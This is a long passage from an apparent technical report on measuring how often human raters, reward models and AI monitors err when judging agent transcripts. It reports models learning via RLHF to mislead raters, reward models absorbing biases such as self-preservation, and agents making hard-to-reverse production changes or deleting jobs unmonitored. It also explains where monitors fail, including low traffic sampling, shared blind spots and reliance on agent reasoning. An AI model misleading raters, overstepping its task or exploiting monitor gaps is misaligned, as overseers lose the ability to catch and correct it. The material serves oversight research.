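Training can also change how often raters are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared an imperfect reward with one given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Under the imperfect reward, models learned to persuade raters even when the output was wrong. Under the exact reward, correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, the exact reward gave models no incentive to improve their explanations, and unconvinced raters often answered "unsure". A rise in approval during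 training is therefore weak evidence that answers are getting better, and a developer can't assume that raters' error rates from before training still apply.

### Accurate labels that still teach a bias

A reward model can learn a bias even from raters who judge every pair correctly, because comparisons record which answer was better but not why. If the better answers also tend to mention a particular brand, the reward model may learn to reward mentions of that brand.

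In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built such a model. For prompts containing "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. Human labelers showed a similar pattern. Yet when the content was otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the version without "AI".

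The reward model trained on these rankings did become biased toward the word "AI", giving the higher score to the version that contained it in 77% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 20% to 60%, and reinforcement learning raised it to nearly 100%. The researchers got similar results from best-of-n sampling with nine other biases, including brand promotion and self-preservation.

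Outside reward models didn't solve the problem. Four of them scored answers without the word higher when content was similar, but they still selected answers with the word because the good answers contained it. Three reward models designed to resist such exploitation also failed to separate the word from answer quality. Two of these slowed the spread of the word, but answer quality also improved much less with them.

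Relabeling helped only after several rounds. In each round, the researchers collected rankings of new answers, added them to the old data, trained a new reward model, and restarted training from the initial language model. The word "AI" spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and its spread became much weaker only in the fifth. By then, many new pairs had "AI" in both answers, so those pairs no longer trained the reward model to favour the word. Answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

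It is not known whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between quality and an unwanted habit. But Hahm and colleagues found that the bias spread even when only 5% of the comparisons favoured it. To test for the link, developers can edit answers so that the versions differ only in the suspected habit, then check which version the reward model scores higher. Adding these edited pairs to the training data, with labels that ignore the habit, should weaken the link.

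### When to relabel

Labels become less representative as the model's outputs change during training, so a developer should save part of the labeling budget to check the reward model on later outputs. The average reward is a better guide to when to check than the number of training steps. It is also better than KL divergence for comparing methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. It is reasonable to check each time the average reward rises by one standard deviation of the starting model's scores, which is about the gain from picking the best of four answers.

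No experiment has established the best numbers, but this schedule would detect the problems described above:

| When | Who compares what | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Usual raters compare pairs of the starting model's answers | At least 2,000 for a new reward model, or a few hundred to correct an existing one |
| At every check | Usual raters compare current answers with the starting model's on random prompts | 200 |
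| At every check | Usual raters compare current answers with each other, mainly where the reward model is unsure | 400 |
| At every check | Usual raters and better-informed experts separately compare the same random pairs of current answers | 100 |

The 200 comparisons with the starting model show whether the reward still predicts people's choices. Raters shouldn't know which answer is new. If the scores predict that people will prefer the new answers 80% of the time but they prefer them only 70%, the gap is about three standard errors. If the reward has risen since the last check but the win rate hasn't, the developer should return to the earlier model and retrain the reward model before continuing.

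The 400 comparisons between current answers are for that retraining. They should count for more than the old labels, because new data diluted the old bias slowly in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. They aren't a random sample, so estimating accuracy from them requires weighting them.

In this schedule, only the 100 pairs that experts also judge can reveal a bias shared by the usual raters. In the length example, experts who judged quality correctly would disagree with the raters on about 9 of these pairs at the start and 25 once the answers had become similar in quality. The raters would have chosen the longer answer in every disagreement. Even with 9 disagreements, chance alone would make the raters favor the same side each time, whether longer or shorter, only once in 256 times. If the experts find such a pattern, the developer should correct the instructions and replace the affected labels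 before collecting more from the same raters.

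## Comparing several raters when none is a gold standard

Several of the checks described so far need someone whose labels are right, such as the experts who judge the same 100 pairs as the usual raters. A developer may have only a few fallible raters, such as a monitor, a team of reviewers and perhaps a judge built on another company's model. The developer can still estimate how often each rater errs from the pattern of agreement among them. But this requires an assumption about how the raters' errors are related, and the estimates can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

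### Counting facts and unknowns

One monitor verdict and one reviewer verdict per transcript provide three independent facts for five unknowns, which is why the same four counts fitted such different situations earlier. A third rater adds two unknowns, a sensitivity and a specificity, but three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so they provide seven independent facts for seven unknowns. In general, K raters provide 2^K − 1 facts for 2K + 1 unknowns.

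| Design | Facts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one population | 15 | 9 |

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second population can take the place of a third rater. Suppose that coding agents misbehave in 20% of transcripts and research agents in 5%. The monitor flags 24% of the coding transcripts and 13.5% of the research transcripts, and the reviewers flag 15.6% and 5.4%. Each population provides three facts. If each rater has the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds only one unknown, its base rate, so six facts determine six unknowns. The base rates must differ, because otherwise the second population adds no new information.

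Equal error rates across the two populations are a strong assumption. Suppose the research agents' misbehaviour is subtler, so that the monitor catches 60% of it instead of 80% and the reviewers catch 50% instead of 70%. The method would then estimate the research agents' base rate at 2.3% instead of the true 5%, and the monitor's sensitivity at 0.83, which is higher than its true value in either population. All six estimates would lie between 0 and 1, so nothing in the data would show that the assumption had failed.

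### Error rates from covariances

With three raters, the error rates follow from how often each pair agrees. Write T for the true label (1 for misbehaviour, 0 otherwise). A rater marks a transcript with probability

(1 − Sp) + J × T,

which is the false-alarm rate when T is 0 and the sensitivity when T is 1. If two raters' errors are conditionally independent, their verdicts vary together only because both depend on T. The constant terms have no effect on the covariance, which leaves J₁ × J₂ times the variance of T:

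C₁₂ = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂.

The developer can calculate C₁₂ without true labels by taking the share of transcripts that both raters mark and subtracting the product of the shares that each marks. In the running example, the share that both the monitor and the reviewers mark is 0.0578. Subtracting 0.17 × 0.088 leaves 0.0428, which equals 0.09 × 0.70 × 0.68.

Now add a third judge with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.85, so that its J is 0.60. Its covariance is 0.0378 with the monitor and 0.0367 with the reviewers. Multiplying the monitor's two covariances and dividing by the third removes the other two raters:

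J_monitor² = (C_monitor,reviewers × C_monitor,judge) / (C_reviewers,judge × π(1 − π)).

With a known base rate of 10%, this gives 0.49, and the monitor's J is 0.70, which is correct. A developer who used the reviewers' 8.8% as the base rate would get 0.74. The ratio of two raters' J values doesn't depend on the base rate, so the method can rank raters even when nobody knows how common misbehaviour is.

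The method needs many transcripts that all three raters have judged. With 400 such transcripts, the 95% margin of error on the monitor's J is about ±0.21, compared with ±0.13 if the reviewers' labels were all correct.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

If the base rate is unknown, the share of transcripts that all three raters mark provides the missing seventh fact. Dawid and Skene published the standard way to use all the patterns together in 1979. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters:

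1. Give each transcript a starting probability of misbehaviour, for example 1 if most raters mark it and 0 if not.
2. Treat these probabilities as labels, and calculate the base rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity from them.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to update each transcript's probability. The new odds are the odds of the base rate, multiplied by Se / (1 − Sp) for each rater who marked the transcript and by (1 − Se) / Sp for each rater who didn't.
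4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the running example, majority voting gives the monitor a sensitivity of 0.87 in the first round. The second round lowers it to 0.84, and later rounds bring it to the true 0.80. The final probabilities are:

| Who marks the transcript | Transcripts | Probability of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 423 | 99% |
| Monitor and reviewers | 155 | 90% |
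| Reviewers and judge | 129 | 81% |
| Monitor and judge | 312 | 58% |
| Reviewers only | 173 | 20% |
| Monitor only | 810 | 7% |
| Judge only | 1,236 | 4% |
| Nobody | 6,762 | 0.2% |

A majority vote would treat the first four rows alike. The algorithm gives the reviewers' marks more weight because they rarely flag a harmless transcript, which it infers from the patterns alone.

The same counts fit equally well if 90% of transcripts contain misbehaviour and every rater is worse than chance. The developer has to rule this out by assuming that at least one chosen rater is better than chance, which is usually safe.

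### What shared errors do to the estimates

Suppose that the monitor catches every case that the reviewers catch, while the third judge still errs independently of both. The overlap raises the covariance between the monitor and the reviewers from 0.043 to 0.057, and the formula attributes the increase to accuracy:

| Rater | True J | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with overlapping errors |
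|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Reviewers | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Third judge | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The two raters that share blind spots look better than they are, and the independent judge looks worse than it is. A developer who dropped the rater that looks weakest would remove the only one that could reveal the blind spots the other two share.

The error is larger if the developer has to estimate the base rate too. The seven equations then give a base rate of 7.7% and a sensitivity of 0.90 for the reviewers and 1.006 for the monitor. A sensitivity above 1 is impossible, so software that keeps rates between 0 and 1 would report that the monitor misses practically nothing. These estimates count misbehaviour that both raters tend to miss as harmless.

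With four or more raters, the data provide more observed facts than the model has unknowns, so we can test whether independent errors explain the patterns. Egami and Shin recommend this test and suggest repeating the analysis with different subsets of raters to see whether the results agree. They warn that passing either check does not prove independence. Suppose 10% of cases were misbehaviour, but three tenths of those were so subtle that every rater treated them exactly like harmless work. If the raters' errors were otherwise independent, the model would fit perfectly with a misbehaviour rate of 7%, however many raters there were.

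### Letting error rates vary with the transcript

Raters often make the same mistakes because some items are harder than others. If long transcripts confuse both people and models, the raters' errors will be correlated across all transcripts but may be independent among transcripts of similar length. Egami and Shin use this idea to weaken the Dawid–Skene assumption that errors are independent among items with the same true label. Their method, *debiased inference with multiple imperfect measurements*, lets each rater's error rates depend on recorded features such as length, language or a text embedding, and assumes independence only among items that share both the true label and these features.

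The method first estimates these error rates, for instance with a version of the algorithm above. It then applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each verdict, which turns it into (X − (1 − Sp)) / J, where X is 1 for a mark and 0 otherwise. For the monitor in the running example, a flag becomes 1.29 and no flag becomes −0.14. These numbers average 1 over transcripts with misbehaviour and 0 over harmless ones, so they can replace the missing true labels in a later calculation.

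The method combines at least three raters to reduce the effect of inaccuracies in the estimated error rates, which are never exact. It multiplies the corrected verdicts in pairs and in triples, then takes three times the average pair product minus twice the average triple product. Suppose small mistakes in the error rates make each rater's corrected verdict average 1 + e on misbehaviour instead of 1. The pair products then average about 1 + 2e and the triple products about 1 + 3e, so the result is about 3(1 + 2e) − 2(1 + 3e) = 1. The remaining error is of order e², or about 0.03 when e is 0.1.

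Egami and Shin tested the method in a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, with raters whose errors were generated independently. They estimated how advertisements on Facebook and television differ in tone. With the three best raters, 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.8% of runs using the new method, but in only 1.8% using majority votes. With 15 raters, the majority-vote intervals still contained it in only 54% of runs.

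The new method was tested on real data, where independence was not guaranteed. The test used 1,412 online complaints in China to study whether officials conceal accusations of wrongdoing from their superiors. Expert labels gave a regression coefficient of −1.04. Labels from single language models gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39, and combining three models with the new method gave −0.84. The new method's 95% intervals contained the expert value in 86% of resamples, compared with 15–57% for single models and 98% for a method that used 500 expert labels. Two of the three models, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, came from the same family, which may partly explain why coverage was below 95%.

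Egami and Shin advise against treating raters from one family as independent. Their method allows any dependence within a group of raters, as long as there are at least three groups whose errors are independent of each other. For example, two GPT models, two Claude models and an open model would make three groups. They suggest adding human annotators as another group, even if people are less accurate than the models, because people tend to make different mistakes. The annotators must not see the models' answers.

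If experts can label a random sample, the developer no longer needs the independence assumption. The developer can then use the combined verdict as the scorer in PPI, with the expert labels correcting for errors the raters share.

### Modeling human errors and order bias together

Some shared or systematic errors have a known cause that a developer can build into the model. For example, judges that compare two answers often favour the one in a particular position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates this bias together with the error rates of human raters, updating both as new comparisons arrive. Its model gives each human rater a table of probabilities for reporting "A", "tie" or "B" given the underlying verdict. It gives each judge one number for order bias, which helps answer A when A comes first and hurts it when A comes second.

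Separating order bias from preference requires showing the judge every pair in both orders, because with only one order a strong preference and a strong bias would look the same. Suppose that, leaving out ties, the judge picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. The log-odds of picking A are then about 2 and 0. Their average, 1, is the judge's preference without the order effect, equivalent to picking A 73% of the time. Half their difference, also 1, is the order bias.

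The method also requires letting raters answer "tie", because forced choices hide ties just as they hide "unclear" verdicts. In a simulation of 1,000 comparisons, turning ties into forced choices made the estimated share of ties about ten percentage points too low, and more data did not reduce the error.

On simulated data the method recovered the raters' error rates and distinguished a judge with order bias from one without it. The test on real data used summaries of news articles that three experts, five crowdworkers and GPT-4o-mini had assessed. Zhang and colleagues hid one person's verdicts at a time and predicted them from everyone else's:

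| Prediction based on | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the other people | 45% | 65% |
| BayesJudge, people only | 44% | 69% |
| BayesJudge, GPT-4o-mini only | 60% | 39% |
| BayesJudge, both | 65% | 42% |

With only human raters, the five crowdworkers determined the consensus. Adding one language model judge moved the estimated verdicts towards the experts and away from the crowdworkers. Someone who already trusts the experts will consider this an improvement, but the labels alone can't show which group is right.

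The result also depends on BayesJudge's assumption that order bias is the judge's only fault, although the model gives human raters a full table of possible errors. If the judge favored long summaries, the model would count that bias as a real preference for them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and outline an extension for length and similar features.

### When judges accept too much

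*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that are biased in the same direction. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, and the labeling for five of those took about 200 hours. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which gives a J of only about 0.2. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

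A majority vote of 14 judges still misstated a model's share of valid feedback by up to 4.8 percentage points, even after the researchers repaired most of the judges' badly formatted answers. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

No voting rule can catch an error that every judge misses, and more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently caught 15% of the invalid items, only about 10% would have got past all 14. Another 2% were caught by all 14, which would be practically impossible if the judges' errors were independent. The judges evidently found the same mistakes easy or hard to catch.

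Jain and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the share of each model's feedback that each judge accepted. It uses the straight line from the first section and estimates an accuracy for each model and a sensitivity and specificity for each judge. These make only 42 unknowns, and the 14 × 14 table has 196 acceptance rates to fit them to. Yet without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points, worse than voting.

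The formula shows why 196 facts were not enough. Another way to write the acceptance rate is

p = Se − J × (share of invalid feedback).

If every model produced 1.5 times as much invalid feedback, and every judge's J were two thirds as large while its sensitivity were unchanged, all 196 rates would stay the same. So the table can't show whether the models make more mistakes or the judges detect fewer, however many models and judges it contains. The Dawid–Skene algorithm avoids this by using the verdicts on each item, so a developer should store those verdicts, not just the totals.

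With human labels for one model's feedback, the regression did as well as the best voting rule, and with labels for five models its error fell to 1.2 points. That last figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because it isn't comparable with the 2.8 points for voting. Calibrating on five of the six labeled models left only one to test on, so 1.2 is an average of single errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six. The models were also so similar in accuracy that predicting each one's accuracy from the average of the other five, without using the judges, would have given an average error of only 2.3 points. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges, which was clearly false in Fiedler's experiments.

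### Correlated errors in panels of monitors

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) measured more directly how much models' errors overlap. It compared 16 models that scored 2,904 transcripts of coding agents for severity from 1 to 10. The researchers had inserted failures such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions. They subtracted each model's score from a reference score and calculated how strongly these errors correlated between models. The correlation was 0.78 for one pair of Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Errors were not similarly correlated within the Gemini family.

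One transcript shows how models from the same family can err in the same direction. An agent asked to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, changing data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the violation but scored it 2 because the fix was correct and nothing had broken. Two newer Claude models scored it 5, partly because the damage was recoverable. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7. Averaging more scores from these Claude models would not have removed their shared underestimate.

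The design effect described earlier for human raters also applies to panels of models. If every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.78, adding a second judge reduces the variance of the average error by 11%, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 1.3 independent judges. If the correlation is 0.3, three judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones.

In Apollo Research's tests, averaging different models consistently beat averaging several runs of one model. Repeated runs removed some random variation but left the model's bias in place, and the strongest models gained little from them. Two cheap models together often did better than one expensive model. The best panels all combined models from different families, but they were only slightly better than the best single model. The rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.90 for the best single model, 0.91 for the best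 pair and 0.92 for the best trio. These gains are upper limits, because Apollo chose the best panels and measured them on the same data.

Apollo Research warns that the reference scores came from language models too. Its grading pipeline used several models and rounds of review, and was told which failure had been inserted. The researchers adjusted it until it matched their judgment in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. A judge therefore scores well by agreeing with the pipeline, whether or not the pipeline is right. Mistakes in the reference also raise the measured correlations, because they shift the apparent errors of all judges at once. But they would also raise correlations between judges from different families, so they can't easily explain why correlations were so high within two of the families. The ranking of models and the exact value of 0.78 are less certain than the existence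 of family-wide errors.

### Consistency is not validity

Developers sometimes test a judge by asking it the same question again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in this and other ways, collecting about 541,000 judgments. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means perfect repetition. Yet Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

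Judges' accuracy on one task also poorly predicted their accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they are objectively correct answers. Developers therefore need to recheck error rates estimated from a panel's work on one kind of item before using them on another.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, take a more favourable view of consistency. They propose assessing judges without human labels, arguing that human labels are unreliable. In their test, a judge compares every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders. They count how often the judge's preference changes when the order is swapped, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Across 13 models, these two measures correlated at 0.79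 to 0.89 with results on benchmarks that have reference labels. On complex tasks, people also changed about a third of their preferences when the order was swapped.

Those correlations make consistency an easy way to screen out weak judges. They probably arise because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so a particular judge's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate. The order test would detect the position bias that simple repetition missed. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both parts of the test, because its verdict would not depend on the order and length gives a consistent ranking.

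For the same reason, repeated runs of one model can't replace separate raters in the Dawid–Skene algorithm. If three runs of the monitor in the running example agreed on every transcript, the algorithm would estimate a base rate of 17% and perfect accuracy for all three.

### When another rater adds information

Another rater is useful if it errs on different items from the raters the developer already has. In the running example, 47% of the monitor's flags are correct. A second monitor that copied the first would flag the same transcripts, so the probability that each contains misbehaviour would still be 47%. The independent third judge has a lower J than the monitor, but its verdicts would split the flags into 735 transcripts of which 82% contain misbehaviour and 965 of which 21% do, so reviewers with limited time could start with the first group.

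To make raters less likely to err on the same items, a developer can reasonably start by using models from separate families and randomly varying the prompts, so that one badly worded instruction doesn't affect them all. Giving raters different evidence probably helps more. For example, a person who runs the agent's code may find a fault that isn't visible in the transcript. When several raters come from one family, the developer can first average their scores and count the average as one rating, so that the family doesn't outvote the other raters.

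A developer can measure whether two raters' errors are independent only on items with known answers, such as planted cases. The monitor misses 20% of misbehaviour and the reviewers miss 30%, so if their errors were independent, both would miss 6%, or between two and three of 40 known cases. If the monitor caught everything the reviewers caught, both would miss eight. Independent errors would produce six or more joint misses only about 3% of the time, so 40 cases are usually enough to reveal the larger overlap.

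## Testing raters and scorers on cases with known answers

Comparing raters with one another can't reveal a mistake they all make. To find such mistakes, a developer needs transcripts whose answers don't depend on those raters' judgement.

### Planted faults

Suppose a developer plants 60 cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts that reviewers read, and the reviewers catch 42. Their measured sensitivity is 0.70, with a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.82. Because the developer knows the answers in advance, the test reveals even the cases that every reviewer misses. To measure false accusations, the developer also needs transcripts known to be harmless.

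The result applies to real misbehaviour only as far as the planted cases resemble it. Suppose two thirds of real cases are blatant and one third subtle, and the reviewers catch 85% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones, or 70% overall. If every planted case were blatant, the developer would measure a sensitivity of 0.85 and correct the reviewers' rate of 8.8% to 8.2%, when the true rate is 10%. If every planted case were subtle, the developer would measure a sensitivity of 0.40 and correct the rate to 17.9%.

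Researchers use several methods to make planted transcripts realistic. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) removed the instructions that had induced the misbehaviour, changed the original task as little as possible, and aimed for up to three variants of each violation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 transcripts that one model wrote and revised until another model judged them realistic. A transcript can be realistic in its details and still show atypical behaviour. Those 500 transcripts showed flagrant acts such as stealing a model's weights, which are probably easier to recognise than a quietly weakened test.

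A batch full of planted cases may also make reviewers more alert than usual, whereas Anthropic sees carelessness in users who rarely encounter a malicious command. Spreading the planted cases over several weeks of ordinary review reduces this problem.

### How AI companies test their monitors

GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published information about monitoring their own agents' actions after they occur. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions.

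Anthropic's Claude Code monitor was tested on four sets of attacks. It caught 91% of the 187 attacks in one set, all 37 simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, 98% of another 46, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include an attack. The edited transcripts may be the closest to everyday work, but there were only five, and a monitor that catches only 55% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in 20.

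Results vary widely between kinds of planted case. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that a newer monitor flagged all synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real transcripts that showed recklessness or a security risk. The monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a METR staff member devised. An average over these tests would depend mainly on how many cases of each kind they included.

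A flagged transcript must also get through later filters before a person sees it. GovAI criticised Anthropic for not reporting how many synthetic attacks reach human review. The April update includes one test, in which staff planted five transcripts in a day's traffic. The second stage, which discards 95% of flags, passed on four. With so few cases, the true share it passes on could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also updates these filters regularly without testing how the changes affect sensitivity.

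If the stages of a review process err independently, their catch rates multiply. For example, if the monitor in the running example catches 80% of misbehaviour, a filter passes on 80% of those cases, and reviewers recognise 70% of what they receive, the whole process catches about 45%.

A monitor can also miss incidents because it reads too little of the traffic. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic of which the company's monitor read only 0.2%. If the monitor samples exchanges independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange from an incident that spans 100. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 2026 post by Anthropic, reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

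The running example shows why the perfect match between OpenAI's monitor and employees' own flags, described earlier, is weak evidence. Suppose that 667 of the 1,000 cases are blatant and 333 are subtle, and that the monitor catches all the blatant cases and 133 of the subtle ones, giving it a sensitivity of 0.80. If employees notice only blatant cases, the monitor will have flagged everything they report, however many reports they file. The comparison can rule out a monitor that overlooks obvious misbehaviour, but it can't reveal the 200 subtle cases that this one misses.

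### Tasks with checkable results

A computer can check the results of some tasks, for example by running code against tests that neither the agent nor the reviewer has seen. These checks reveal errors in work that looks convincing to a reader. In *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), two teams of engineers at Meta reviewed 56 code changes by an AI agent without seeing the test results. Of the 36 changes that failed hidden tests, one team called three incorrect and the other called four incorrect. Across both teams, about 54% of the verdicts on these changes were "correct" and 36% were "undecidable".

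The engineers spent only about five minutes on each change, and the researchers did not choose the 56 changes at random. Even so, a judge calibrated on such verdicts would learn to approve broken code. When the researchers instead calibrated a judge on test results and showed it a reference solution, its agreement with the tests rose from 0.36 to 0.60, though the held-out set contained only 13 failures. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

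Tests can mislead because they check only what their author thought of. Code can pass every test and still introduce a security hole. Tasks with good tests may also differ from the tasks a developer needs a judge for, such as open-ended redesigns.

### What happened later

Later events can reveal misbehaviour that nobody flagged, including in transcripts that nobody read. The August commentary describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted many computing jobs. The agent was outside the monitoring system, and staff discovered the problem only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

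Such discoveries can take a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic didn't find a January incident until August. US Rep. Casar's office wrote that, by Anthropic's account, another incident went undetected for about three months. A recent month without known incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Harm that nobody notices never produces a label, and outcomes also depend on luck, since a reckless command may do no damage.

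Ordinary workflow outcomes are more plentiful but noisy. To calibrate a judge, Shahidi and colleagues labeled code changes by whether they were merged or abandoned, but people abandon changes for many reasons. Among 57 changes that reviewers had abandoned with a stated reason, only 27 had comments about a problem visible in the code. Others were duplicates, had been superseded, or had gone stale and been closed by a bot.

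AutoRefine tries to filter out such labels with a *teacher*, a language model that sees both the outcome and what the judge sees. If the teacher can't explain the outcome from what the judge sees, it drops the label. It dropped the labels of 60% of the changes abandoned after review and 5.5% of the merged ones. Another model then rewrites the judge's instructions to bring its verdicts closer to the remaining labels.

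To test the filter, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The teacher reduced the share of wrong labels only from 24.9% to 20.4%. It kept 19 of 22 abandoned changes whose labels had been flipped to "merged", so bad changes that looked good remained in the training data. A developer should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on unfiltered labels, as Shahidi and colleagues did, because filtering the test set would remove many of the failures that are hardest to see.

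After recalibration, the judge's agreement with outcomes rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes and fell from 0.50 to −0.02 on 16 older ones. Both samples are small, but the results fit the earlier advice to recalibrate when an agent or its tasks change.

### Slower expert re-examination

Experts with more time can find both missed cases and false accusations in real transcripts. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* compares three ordinary annotators with expert-adjudicated verdicts on 1,000 possibly toxic responses. The annotators' sensitivity was between 0.79 and 0.86 and their specificity between 0.80 and 0.93. The experts judged 65% of the responses toxic, while the annotators reported 54%, 63% and 60%. All three rates were too low, so averaging them would not have removed the bias.

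Finding reviewers' false accusations takes much less work than finding their misses. If reviewers in the running example label 400 random transcripts, they flag about 35. An expert who rechecks those 35 will find that about seven are harmless, which puts the reviewers' specificity at about 0.98. But to find the 12 or so cases the reviewers missed, the expert would have to read all 365 transcripts they cleared.

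Experts can mislead if they share the reviewers' assumptions or see the earlier verdicts. More time doesn't help if the evidence is missing, so experts should have access to logs and be able to run the code. On a question such as toxicity, experts may apply a different standard from the people whose views the label is meant to represent.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer can test for a particular bias by changing a feature that should not affect the verdict, such as the length of an agent's explanations or the order of two answers. Different reviewers should read the two versions, because someone who sees both may notice the change. Random errors will change some verdicts in each direction, so the developer should look for an imbalance. Suppose that, across 200 pairs, reviewers flag misbehaviour only in the short version of 30 pairs and only in the long version of 10. If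 length had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 tests, so long explanations probably make misbehaviour harder to notice.

This test needs no true labels, but it can't show which of two conflicting verdicts is right. Edits can change more than the developer intended, for instance if shortening a transcript removes evidence. A large edit may also affect the verdict more than the smaller differences between real transcripts do.

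An agent's reasoning may bias a monitor too. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a second-hand account, reports that a monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. In one of those incidents, the model had wrongly concluded that a real environment was a simulation, and a monitor that reads such reasoning may make the same mistake. But reasoning can contain legitimate context, and removing it may cause false alarms. The developer should therefore run the same comparison on transcripts known to be harmless.

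### Correcting the reviewers' rate

The reviewers' estimated error rates can now correct their reported rate in the same way that Rogan–Gladen corrects a monitor's:

π = (r − (1 − Sp_H)) / (Se_H + Sp_H − 1).

With r = 8.8% and a specificity of 0.98, the numerator is 0.068. The planted cases put sensitivity between 0.58 and 0.82, so the true rate is between 0.068/0.80 = 8.5% and 0.068/0.56 = 12.1%. Without planted cases, the developer has to assume plausible error rates, and assuming a sensitivity between 0.6 and 0.9 and a specificity between 0.97 and 0.99 puts the true rate between 6.7% and 13.2%.

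Most of the improvement comes from assuming that specificity is exactly 0.98, which planted misbehaviour can't establish. If specificity could be anywhere from 0.97 to 0.99, the range with planted cases would be 7.3% to 13.7%, about as wide as the range based on assumptions alone. Re-examining the transcripts that reviewers marked is therefore as important as planting cases.

These ranges leave out sampling error in the 8.8%. If that figure came from 400 random labels, the corrected rate of 10% would have a 95% margin of about ±4.4 points, even with specificity known exactly. This margin combines the sampling error from the 400 labels with the uncertainty from 60 planted cases. The labels account for about 85% of the variance, so adding only planted cases would barely narrow the interval.

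For rare events, the developer has to know specificity even more precisely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if the true rate is 0.1%, a labeler that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items overstates the rate by 90%.

### Bounds that allow any dependence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* shows how to use evidence about raters without assuming anything about how their errors are related. Suppose that the reviewers' sensitivity is at least a and their specificity at least b. They mark at least a × π of all transcripts correctly, so r can't be less than a × π. They can't mark more than all the misbehaviour and a share 1 − b of the harmless transcripts. Rearranging these two limits gives

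(r + b − 1) / b ≤ π ≤ r / a.

The earlier range of 6.0% to 14.7% came from these bounds. Replacing its assumed minimum sensitivity of 0.60 with the 0.58 from the planted cases raises the upper end to 15.2%. The range is wider than those calculated from planted cases above because it is calculated without upper limits on the reviewers' accuracy. The developer can calculate another range for each additional rater and keep only the part where all the ranges overlap. This works even if the raters miss the same cases, because each range depends on only one rater's error rates.

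In the paper's toxicity data, GPT-4 marked 56.2% of the responses as toxic. Given its measured error rates, the true share could be between 49.7% and 70.7%, or between 46.8% and 74.4% after allowing for sampling error in those rates. Experts judged 65% to be toxic. Adding two weaker models' votes did not narrow either range. Recording only the number of positive votes, not which models cast them, would have widened the first range to 34.8–73.1%.

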